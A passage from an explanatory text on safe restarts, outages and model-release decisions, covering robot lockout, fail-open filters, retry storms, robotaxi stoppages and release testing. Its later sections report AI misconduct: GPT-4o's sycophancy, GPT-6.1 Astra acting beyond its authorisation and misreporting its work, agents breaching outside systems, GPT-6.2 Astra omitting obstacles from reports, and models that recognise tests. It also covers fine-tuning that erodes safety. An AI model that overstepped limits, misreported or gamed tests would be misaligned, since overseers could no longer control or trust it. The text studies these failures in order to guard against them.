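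They also documented an injury involving a demolition robot, which an operator drives by remote control. The operator had repositioned the robot and reached for its power cable with the controller still at his waist. The controller bumped against the robot, which moved and pinned him against a wall. The robot could still accept commands because he had not put it into emergency stop. An enabling switch on the controller might also have prevented the movement, since a bump is unlikely to hold the switch in its middle position.

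### The dispute over small jobs

OSHA's exemption for small adjustments covers only jobs that are routine, repetitive and integral to production. Employers and safety specialists disagree about which jobs qualify, and about whether control-circuit devices such as interlocks can replace a lock.

The trade article *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) presents the case for flexibility. Mike Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors who has investigated more than 80 deaths, estimates that about 95% of repairs after a breakdown need power at some point. He argues that the law requires control of hazardous energy, not zero energy, and that people will defeat safeguards that make their job impossible. At a car-parts supplier near Detroit, an operator had to enter a robot cell to set a gauge, but opening the gate cut power to both the gauge and the robot. A maintenance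 worker spent 40 minutes disabling the interlock. The robot later started while the operator was inside, but she escaped serious injury.

Supporters of control-circuit devices can also cite their reliability. The draft that Nelson Shea previewed required the more critical safety functions to have either a redundant design or a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 in ten million per hour. That limit equals about one dangerous failure per function in 258 years of continuous use.

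But that figure covers only faults in the equipment, not a colleague who presses reset or a maintenance worker who disables an interlock. The draft also set lower requirements for some of the functions that matter most to a person inside the cell. On a scale from a (lowest) to e, it required Performance Level d for speed limits, enabling switches and monitored stops, but only c for the emergency stop, b for the interlock against restarting and a for single point of control. A padlock is easier to judge because, if it is on the right switch, the power stays off until someone removes it.

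Full lockout takes time. If a machine jams 30 times a shift and each lockout takes five minutes, the crew loses two and a half hours, and some of them will start reaching in without locking it out. Taubitz recommends listing every task in advance, including repairs, and identifying which parts need power for each. In the Detroit case, a separate power supply for the gauge would have let the operator lock out the robot and still do the job. Planning by task is better than a blanket rule or a broad exemption, but it works best when done before the cell is built.

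The argument about power also applies only to tasks that require power. Removing a strip of plastic from a forklift or fetching tools from the top of a robot does not require it, so the only reason to leave the machine live is to save time.

### What networks and learned behaviour add

The official guidance is older than many of the robots now in use. OSHA's *Robotics* page still directs readers to the September 2021 manual, which relies on the 2012 American robot standard, and to the 1984 NIOSH alert. That alert lets people enter a robot's area while the robot is only on "hold", not isolated. According to The Robot Report, the United States adopted both parts of the 2025 ISO standard in August 2025 and in October added a third part for companies that use robots, whom the ISO standard does not cover. CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition of Part 2, gives European countries until March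 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

Full lockout protects against commands sent over a network, because a command can't move an arm that has no power. If the job needs power, the technician depends on the control system to reject commands from outside. The 2025 edition of Part 2 has clauses on local and remote control and on remote interventions, and it adds cybersecurity requirements. A technician can also disconnect the robot from the network before entering its work area, if its safety functions don't depend on the connection.

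A mobile robot carries its own battery, so opening a wall switch does not isolate it. OSHA's standard exempts plug-in equipment if unplugging it removes the hazard and the worker keeps control of the plug. Unplugging a mobile robot from its charger would not remove the hazard, because the battery can still drive the wheels. The technician needs a lockable disconnect on the robot itself, and may also have to block off the area to keep the fleet's other robots out. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) excludes the hazards of driving when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform or driverless truck, so a company has to find rules for the moving base elsewhere.

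Locking out a robot's motors does not block over-the-air updates if its computer stays on. Suppose a technician leaves the computer on to preserve the calibration, and during the repair the supplier installs a new *policy*, the learned rule that turns camera images into movements. The technician stays safe throughout, but the robot restarts with behaviour that nobody on site has seen. Inspecting the area for tools and people before the restart would not reveal the change.

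The simplest precaution is to block updates before the lockout begins and record which version is installed. OSHA's manual recommends checking whether anyone has altered the safety settings by comparing their *checksums*, which are short codes calculated from the settings. An operator would need a separate checksum for the policy, because one calculated only from the safety settings would not change when the policy does. A changed policy checksum does not show what the robot will do differently, so the first run should then be slow, with nobody in reach. The manual says that robots which adjust their own programs can create new hazards, but its maintenance advice does not treat learned movements separately. Neither part of the ISO standard has a clause heading on software updates or learned behaviour, though broader clauses may apply to them.

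Errors in learned perception can also cause unsafe automatic restarts. The forklift's sensor probably didn't detect the coordinator at all, but a camera system may detect a crouching technician and classify the shape as a box. If the robot is set to resume when only objects remain, it will then restart with the technician still there.

Even a low error rate can put people at risk. Suppose a plant clears 20 jams a day on 250 days a year, and one time in ten somebody is still within the robot's reach when the system checks. If the system misses one such person in a thousand, the robot will restart with someone in reach about once every two years. Requiring a person to press reset from a spot outside the cell, with a view of the whole space, adds a check that does not depend on the camera.

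## Starting an AI service cold or after an outage

A chatbot or other online AI service can begin answering requests at startup before all its parts are working. It can also start properly and then collapse within seconds because everyone who was waiting sends a request at once.

### The startup order

Large services run as many identical copies on separate servers. Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. After an outage, each copy starts *cold*, with nothing in memory, and goes through these steps:

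1. Load the weights. The server copies them from storage into the memory of its processors, which can take minutes. The chatbot can't answer without weights, but it can answer with the wrong ones, for instance if the download fails and the server uses last month's copy from its own disk.
2. Load the configuration and input definitions. The configuration includes the chatbot's instructions. Without them the model still answers fluently, but it may no longer refer questions about overdoses to a pharmacist. Input definitions specify what each number fed into a model means. If they are out of date, a model that estimates doses could take a patient's age for their weight and still return a plausible number.
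3. Connect the tools and filters. One tool might be a database of drug interactions. A *safety filter*, often a second model, checks questions and answers, and a monitor records them. The chatbot can answer without any of these.
4. Warm the caches. A *cache* keeps recent results so that the server needn't work them out again. With an empty cache the answers are just as good, but the server can handle fewer requests per second.
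5. Pass the readiness checks. The program that shares out requests among the copies tests whether each one is ready. If it tests only whether the server responds, a copy can pass with its filter missing.
6. Admit traffic, ideally a small share at first. If the service runs agents, it may also resume their unfinished tasks at this point.

The most serious of these gaps occurs when the filter starts after the model. The filter usually has to load its own weights, and if the chatbot's code treats no reply from the filter as approval, every answer goes out unchecked until the filter is ready. At 50 requests a second, a 90-second delay lets through 4,500 unchecked answers per restart, and if the monitor also starts late, there will be no record of them.

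A better readiness check sends a test question that the filter should block, and admits traffic only if the filter blocks the question. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, adopted a more general rule after two outages in late 2025. Its services must now confirm that the systems they depend on are in the expected state before they process anything. But strict checks can take the whole service offline, because if all the copies share one filter and it breaks, they all fail the check together.

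### Failing open or failing closed

A service *fails open* if it carries on without a missing check, and *fails closed* if it refuses requests until the check is back.

The pharmacy's chatbot should fail closed. Patients can telephone a pharmacist if the chatbot is down for a few minutes, whereas one unfiltered answer about a dose could kill somebody. The same reasoning applies to logins. When the system behind one of Cloudflare's login products broke in November 2025, people who tried to log in got an error page, and Cloudflare (2025) reports that none of them reached the application they were logging in to. Failing open would have let strangers into companies' internal systems.

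A bot detector on a hospital's appointment page is safer if it fails open. An hour without the detector would let in some automated traffic, but refusing every visitor would shut out patients. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the company's own detector, which had failed closed for many sites.

Before failing open or closed, Cloudflare's software now tries to "fail stale", which means it keeps using the last good configuration if a new one is unreadable. This works well for a server that is already running, but one that starts cold may have no earlier copy, so someone still has to choose whether it fails open or closed. Keeping the old configuration can also be the wrong choice if the new one was an urgent security fix.

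Sometimes nobody makes the choice, and the system uses a default value. After the same fault, part of Cloudflare's network gave every visitor a bot score of zero. This didn't affect websites that ignored the scores, but those that blocked suspected bots turned away many real people. Rules that use a model's score should therefore treat a missing score differently from a low one.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

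Cloudflare's bot detector is a machine-learning model that scores every request on how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person. A file lists the model's inputs, or *features*, and Cloudflare rebuilt it every five minutes to keep up with new kinds of bots. On 18 November a change to a database's permissions made the query behind the file return duplicate rows. The list normally had about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200. The code that loaded it could not handle the excess and crashed. Visitors saw an error page if their requests went through the newer version of Cloudflare's *proxy*, the program that passes requests on to websites.

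Only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also happened to go down. This misled the engineers, who at first suspected an attack. They did not send out an older file and restart the proxy until 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the errors began.

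Mistakes in a query and a file loader caused this failure, and they could have broken a program with no AI in it. The AI model's weights and predictions played no part. AI contributed indirectly, because a detector needs constant fresh inputs to keep up with attackers. Cloudflare released new software in stages but sent this file to its whole network within seconds.

*Circular dependencies*, where two systems each need the other to be running first, slowed the recovery. Some of the tools staff needed for the repair relied on systems that were down. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had also failed. Cloudflare has since built backup access routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 of its staff practised using them on April 7, 2026.

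Cloudflare reported that even after the good file was in place, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded its customer dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30. Engineers resolved the overload by adding capacity.

### Why an outage can outlast its cause

When an app gets no answer within a set time, called the *timeout*, it usually sends the request again. These retries help if a single request got lost, but after an outage they can keep a repaired service from recovering.

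Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Apps wait 10 seconds for an answer and retry twice, which is the default number of retries in OpenAI's Python toolkit. The service stalls for 20 seconds while requests pile up, then returns at full speed. It handles requests in order of arrival and can't detect which apps have stopped waiting.

| Time since the stall began | New requests per second | Retries per second | Total per second | Queue |
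|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 seconds | 800 | 0 | 800 | Reaches 8,000 |
| 10–20 seconds | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | Reaches 24,000 |
| After 20 seconds, service working again | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 | Grows by 1,400 a second |

When the service returns, it has 24 seconds of work in the queue, so every app times out before its answer is ready, even though the service is running at full capacity. Retries turn each request into three, and the queue keeps growing after the original fault is gone. If the stall had lasted nine seconds, every answer would have arrived within the timeout and there would have been no retries.

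Retries cause this collapse only because the service spends its time on abandoned requests. If all 1,000 answers it produced each second reached someone still waiting, those requests would not come back, and the load would fall below capacity. One remedy, described in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), is to handle new requests before retries. The 800 new requests a second would then fit within the capacity of 1,000. Switching off retries as soon as the service returned would also work. The queue would shrink by 200 requests a second, and after 70 seconds it would be short enough for new requests to get answers in time.

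Empty caches can have the same effect without any retries. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second behind a cache that answers 90% of requests. Together they can serve 3,000 a second. If a restart empties the cache, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle. The requests time out before their results reach the cache, so the cache stays empty.

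In a *metastable failure*, a temporary problem pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the problem has gone. Bronson and colleagues, quoted in Brooker (2021), consider the loop the root cause, not the event that triggered it, because many different events can start the same loop. Reversing a bad update may therefore not be enough to restore the service.

Huang and colleagues also calculated a load below which a system always recovers. It equals the normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the work. Two retries can at most triple the work, so the safe load in the example is 1,000 ÷ 3, or about 333 new requests a second. After a collapse, an operator can turn away enough users to get below that load, then let them back gradually. Operators knowingly run above it in normal use because staying below it all the time would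 leave two-thirds of the capacity idle.

Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, one from inside Twitter and the rest from a search of hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade were metastable. But companies publish reports mainly on serious outages, and the researchers often had to judge from sparse descriptions. Their count is good evidence that metastable failures can be severe, but it can't show what share of restarts end in one.

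### The same failure in a language-model server

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, reproduced the problem in vLLM, a program that runs language models on a server. They sent it requests at 60% of its capacity, raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then returned it to 60% for 12 minutes. Each request timed out after two minutes and could be retried up to three times, so even at the 60% rate, retries could raise the load to 2.4 times capacity, as in the example above.

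Without retries, the most closely studied server recovered eight or nine minutes after the surge. With retries, it delivered no answer to any request sent in the 12 minutes after the surge. The result was the same with two other models.

Zhang and Wang found that cancelling a request when its sender gives up helped but did not restore service. Across the three models, only 13% to 38% of the requests sent after the surge got an answer. Most retries waited almost two minutes in the queue and reached the processor less than half a second before they timed out. The server started processing the text and then cancelled the request, and the next retry went to the back of the queue. Between 79% and 85% of the text the server processed belonged to requests that it later cancelled. vLLM's own counter includes a request only when the first word of the answer appears, so it missed a third to a half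 of all the text processed. An operator relying on it would have underestimated how busy the server was.

Two other measures did restore service on all three models. The first refused retries once they exceeded 10% of first attempts, but on the main model only about half of the requests sent during the surge then got an answer. The second attached each retry to the job already running for the same request, so the retry added no work. Every request got an answer, though some were late. This second measure suits an agent that cannot continue without an answer. A service whose answers are useless after two minutes may do better to refuse retries and cancel abandoned jobs.

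The tests used artificial requests, one type of processor and one timeout. After a smaller surge, to 1.5 times capacity, every model recovered despite the retries, because the backlog was shorter than the timeout. Apps with a ten-minute timeout would set off the same retry loop only if the backlog were much longer.

### Robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote employee to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, which left cars waiting and added to the congestion.

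Waymo said at a March 2026 city hearing, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that it had about 70 remote assistants. Just over 800 of its cars entered the blackout area, and they stopped a total of 1,593 times. Over the 11 hours these figures cover, 7,000 crossings average about 11 a minute, which 70 people could probably have handled. The backlog must have come from requests arriving in bunches, too few assistants on duty or slow replies. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, also blamed the outage's effect on local connectivity.

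A car that waits for permission in a junction is failing closed, in a sense, and here that was not the safe choice. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City staff who called Waymo's emergency line once spent 53 minutes on hold.

The AI had detected the dark signals, and Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure". That seems right about the backlog, but the driving system's cautious rules for requesting help, which Waymo had set when its fleet was smaller, also contributed.

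The event resembles a metastable failure because stopped cars caused congestion that trapped other cars, but here the original cause, the power outage, was still present. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis had to move first because they were blocking others. Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage so that cars no longer need to request human confirmation at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes the backlog of requests but also a human check, so the cars must handle those junctions well enough on their own.

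On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported that police cited a "system failure". 凤凰网科技's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and were programmed to stop where they were. Baidu hasn't confirmed this, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI was at fault. The commentary adds that a draft national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection on their own.

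Baidu's cars began taking passengers in Wuhan again in August, but only in outlying districts with lighter traffic. In one district, users could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) was published in September.

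## Deciding whether a new model version is fit to release

A service can start in the right order and clear its backlog but still perform worse than before because it is running a new model. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the new version should replace the old one, usually by comparing their test scores.

### What a better average can hide

Suppose the pharmacy chain tests a new version of its chatbot on 1,000 questions that the old version has also answered. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and the individual answers break down like this:

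| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Across 1,000 test cases, the new version fixes 50 answers and breaks 30. Each of the 30 is a *negative flip*, a test case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The *negative-flip rate* is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases, here 3%.

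The rise in accuracy from 90% to 92% doesn't determine this rate. The new version makes 80 errors, and anywhere from none to all of them could be negative flips, meaning errors on questions that the old version answered correctly.

Accuracy also gives every question equal weight. If the 50 repaired answers are about opening hours and the 30 broken ones are about drug interactions, the update makes the chatbot more dangerous even though its accuracy rises. Someone has to read the 30 broken answers and judge how much harm each could do.

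Some negative flips, where the old version answers a question correctly and the new one doesn't, happen by chance because a language model's answers vary. If a version had a 90% chance of getting each question right, two runs of it would produce about 90 such flips in 1,000 questions. The number is usually lower because real models get most questions right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. Running the old version twice shows how many flips occur without an update, and repeating the flipped questions several times shows which flips are real.

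Early research on negative flips dealt with image classifiers. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) reduced these flips by training the new model to stay close to the old one, with extra weight on images the old one had classified correctly. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to language models and cut negative flips by up to 40% in a move from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2.

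Negative flips are harder to count for agents, because a task has many steps and more than one acceptable result. If both versions of an agent file an expense claim correctly but the new one also deletes some old receipts, a test that checks only the claim will record no flip.

### People who had learned the old version's faults

Users learn where a system tends to make mistakes and check its work there. An update can make that knowledge outdated.

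In the example, suppose that all 100 of the old version's errors were on questions about children's doses. The pharmacists know this, so they check every answer about children and no others, and they catch all 100 errors. After the update, 50 errors still concern children, and the pharmacists catch those. The 30 new errors concern adults, so nobody catches them. The chatbot's accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%, but the share of patients who end up with a correct answer has fallen from 100% to 97%.

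*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that found this effect. People had to decide when to accept an AI's recommendation, and learned from experience when it was reliable. An update that made the AI more accurate could still make the person and the AI perform worse together, if the new errors were in cases where people had learned to trust it. The paper also proposes measuring *compatibility*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the pharmacy's test, compatibility is 870 out of 900, or 96.7%.

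The experiment used a simple task with quick feedback. Chatbot users may take much longer to notice that a new version makes different errors, since they aren't told when an answer about a dose, for example, is wrong. Telling users which kinds of question the new version answers less well would help them, but the developer can do that only after looking for negative flips.

### Safety lost through fine-tuning

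Instead of building their own model, many companies *fine-tune* a supplier's model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from their own work. This changes some of the same weights that produce the model's safe behaviour, so it can damage that behaviour even on subjects that have little to do with the new examples.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it comply with almost any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened its refusals, though less severely. The second result matters more for a company with good intentions, because nothing in its training data would look suspicious.

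In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws and did not disclose them. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as praise for AI rule over humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none. The researchers chose the questions to bring out this behaviour, so 20% is not an estimate for everyday use. The effect disappeared when they changed the training requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class.

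A supplier's safety test results apply only to the weights it tested. A company that fine-tunes a model has to run the safety tests again, including tests on subjects that its fine-tuning examples don't cover.

### How many test cases a small drop requires

Small tests often miss small regressions. Suppose the old version succeeds at 80% of tasks and the new one at 77%. If a team tests each version on its own random set of cases, the number of cases it needs per version is about

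n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.77. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, which means that a test of two equally good versions will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% *power*, which means that the test will detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The result is about 2,900 cases per version.

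Detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many test cases. Detecting a drop from 80% to 79% takes about 25,600 cases per version.

Running both versions on the same cases usually takes far fewer. With separate sets, one version may happen to get harder cases, and the test has to be large enough to rule that out. With shared cases, both versions face the same difficulty, and only the cases on which they differ carry information about which is better. If s is the share of cases on which they differ and d is the net fall, the number needed is about

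n = [1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²)]² / d²

Each row of this table describes the same fall of three percentage points:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Shared cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 430 |
| 6% | 3% | 780 |
| 9% | 6% | 1,300 |
| 18.4% | 15.4% | 2,900 |

The last row shows the result expected if the two versions' errors were independent, in which case testing both on the same cases has no advantage. Successive versions of a model usually fail on many of the same cases, so the upper rows are more typical.

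These numbers assume independent cases. Three thousand questions made by changing the names in 100 templates may provide little more information than the 100 templates alone. A test that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that the versions are equally good, especially if the test was small. A safer rule is to decide in advance how large a drop is tolerable, then release only if the results rule out a larger one.

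An average is of little use for rare but serious errors. If a team runs 300 cases and sees no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). At that rate, a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day would give about 100 dangerous answers. Testers do better to write cases likely to provoke the error than to rely on a random sample.

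Testing many behaviours raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team runs separate two-sided tests on 20 behaviours at the 5% level and none has changed, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have got worse. Before blocking a release, the team can check whether the decline is real, with little extra work, by repeating the test for that behaviour on fresh cases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

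In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released a new version of its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. This is the best-documented bad update to a chatbot, and more test cases would not have prevented it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, for instance for users' mental health.

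OpenAI typically tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one updated model. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, *reward signals* score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

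Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the thumbs-up signal probably added to the shift toward sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer two points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance one point towards flattery. Any one change leaves the honest answer a point ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer a point ahead, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this.

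OpenAI then reviewed the combined model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems.

The *offline* tests, which use stored questions instead of live users, generally looked good. So did the *A/B test*, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions and usage with other users'. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

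OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Some users may have had the sycophantic version, with or without the new instructions, for about five days.

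The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because training had rewarded the model partly for answers that users liked, which is also what the test measured. A flattering model does well in both training and the test. Running the test on ten times as many users would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the answers.

A small test for flattery might have been enough to detect the change. Suppose someone had followed up on the testers' unease by writing questions in which the user is plainly mistaken or about to do something rash. If the old version flattered the user in 10% of these cases and the new one in 20%, and few cases changed from flattery to no flattery, testing both versions on the same 110 or so questions would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The actual rates are unknown, but users noticed the change within days, so it was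 probably large.

### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model was intended for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation or on how it reported its work to the user.

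Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites the Journal's report that the model would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The Journal also reported that the model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done.

Unauthorized actions and incomplete reports make each other worse. If an agent deletes a folder without permission but reports it, the user can restore the folder from a backup that evening. If the agent doesn't report the deletion, the user may not discover the loss until months later, when the backup is gone.

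Jain told the Journal that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. An agent that stops at every obstacle to ask for permission is safe but not very useful, and training it to persist may also teach it to go around obstacles it should respect. If so, the improvement and the regression in GPT-6.1 Astra may have had the same cause, and OpenAI could not simply remove the regression and keep the improvement.

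GPT-6 Astra was also a demanding standard for GPT-6.1 Astra to meet. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at GPT-6 Astra's release on September 3, reports that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been worse than GPT-6 Astra and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had been willing to release. Jain's statement gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether it was.

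It is unclear how much harm OpenAI prevented by halting the rollout. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies groups of interacting AI agents, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* and compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he noted that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. The comparison is a little too simple, because the version that stays in service sometimes fails too. Whether to release a new version depends on how often each version fails and how badly.

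### Blocking criteria and expert judgement

A *blocking criterion* is a result that stops a release however good the other results are. Without one, a developer tends to weigh all the results together, and a gain in popularity can outweigh a loss in honesty, which is roughly what happened with GPT-4o. Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating deception and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good.

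The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is consistent with the company keeping that commitment, but it doesn't prove that the commitment was the reason, because OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Stanciuc reports that one of OpenAI's agents gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June and that its agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined a call for slower AI development.

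A regression doesn't always block a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, although the company's safety report found that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The two models did about equally well on most tests of alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra was also worse at first at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and OpenAI adjusted when it refuses high-risk requests. GPT-6 Astra had itself been a step back in one respect, because it was harder to monitor through its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem.

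| Version | What improved | What got worse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users' reactions | Sycophancy, which the release process did not test | Released, then rolled back |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Staying in scope, resisting jailbreaks | Ease of monitoring its reasoning | Released with more monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Laziness | Staying in scope, reporting its actions | Withheld |
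| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Cybersecurity skills | Reporting obstacles, resisting jailbreaks | Released after changes to its refusals |

Inaccurate reporting contributed to the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a similar fault. The later fault may have been milder, OpenAI may have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because the model exceeded its authorisation, or the company may have lowered its standard for release. A published threshold would let outsiders tell which explanation is correct. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, argues that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

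A threshold works best if the developer sets it before seeing the results, because a team with a nearly finished product has an incentive to accept a small regression. The threshold also has to account for chance variation in test results. A rule that allows no negative flips would block almost every update. A rule that allows no statistically significant drop would let almost any update through if the test is small enough. For the pharmacy, a workable criterion might allow no confirmed new errors on overdoses and a drop of at most one percentage point on anything else, with enough test cases to measure a drop that small.

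Fixed criteria cover only the faults that someone has thought of. Expert testers can notice a problem that has no test yet, as they did with GPT-4o. But that case doesn't show that a vague objection should always stop a release, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about nine updates in ten, their unease about GPT-4o was weak evidence of a problem.

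A reasonable compromise is to let a tester's objection delay a release until someone has turned it into a test and run it on the old and new versions. If the test finds a problem, the developer can add it to the permanent test set. OpenAI similarly checks that jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing don't work on the new model.

Tests can also lose their value as models improve. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and expects test results to become more misleading over time. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the new version can score as well as the old one and still behave worse in use. Barez raises the related concern that training a model to pass the test that exposed a fault may not remove the fault. A developer who has retrained a withheld model therefore needs new test cases as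 well as the old ones.

Waiting until public release to decide whether a model is fit to use may be too late, because a developer's own staff often use it first. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone inside the company used it. Early evaluation matters most for agents, which can reach outside systems during testing.

### The cost of withholding an update

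Refusing to release an update leaves the old version's faults in place. For example, users of GPT-6 Astra did not get the reduction in laziness that GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought.

In the pharmacy's example, the update removes 50 errors and adds 30. Releasing it reduces total harm only if the new errors are, on average, less than 50/30, or about 1.7, times as harmful as the old ones. If the new errors concern drug interactions and the old ones opening hours, the pharmacy should clearly wait. If they are equally serious, waiting does more harm than releasing.

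The calculation should use the harm that remains after people have checked for errors. If pharmacists already catch most of the old errors, a is small, and even a little harm from unfamiliar errors outweighs the benefit. This favours the old version at first, but its advantage shrinks as users learn the new version's weak points, unless the next update changes them again.

There are often options between releasing the whole update and withholding it. The pharmacy could send questions about opening hours to the new version and keep the old one for questions about medicines, though it would then have to maintain both. It could also release the new version to a small share of users first, but this helps only if someone measures the right behaviour during the trial. If an update combines an urgent security fix in the harness with a new model, the developer can release the fix alone. Separating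 the fix from the fault is harder when both are in the weights, and the developer may have to retrain the model while the old version stays in service.

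## Changing a model or its software while the service runs

A new version that has passed its tests still has to replace the old one, and most online services can't shut down during the switch. Engineers have to decide how many users get the new version at first and how long both versions run side by side.

### Ways to make the change

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot runs on ten servers that can each handle 6 requests a second, and customers send 50 a second at busy times.

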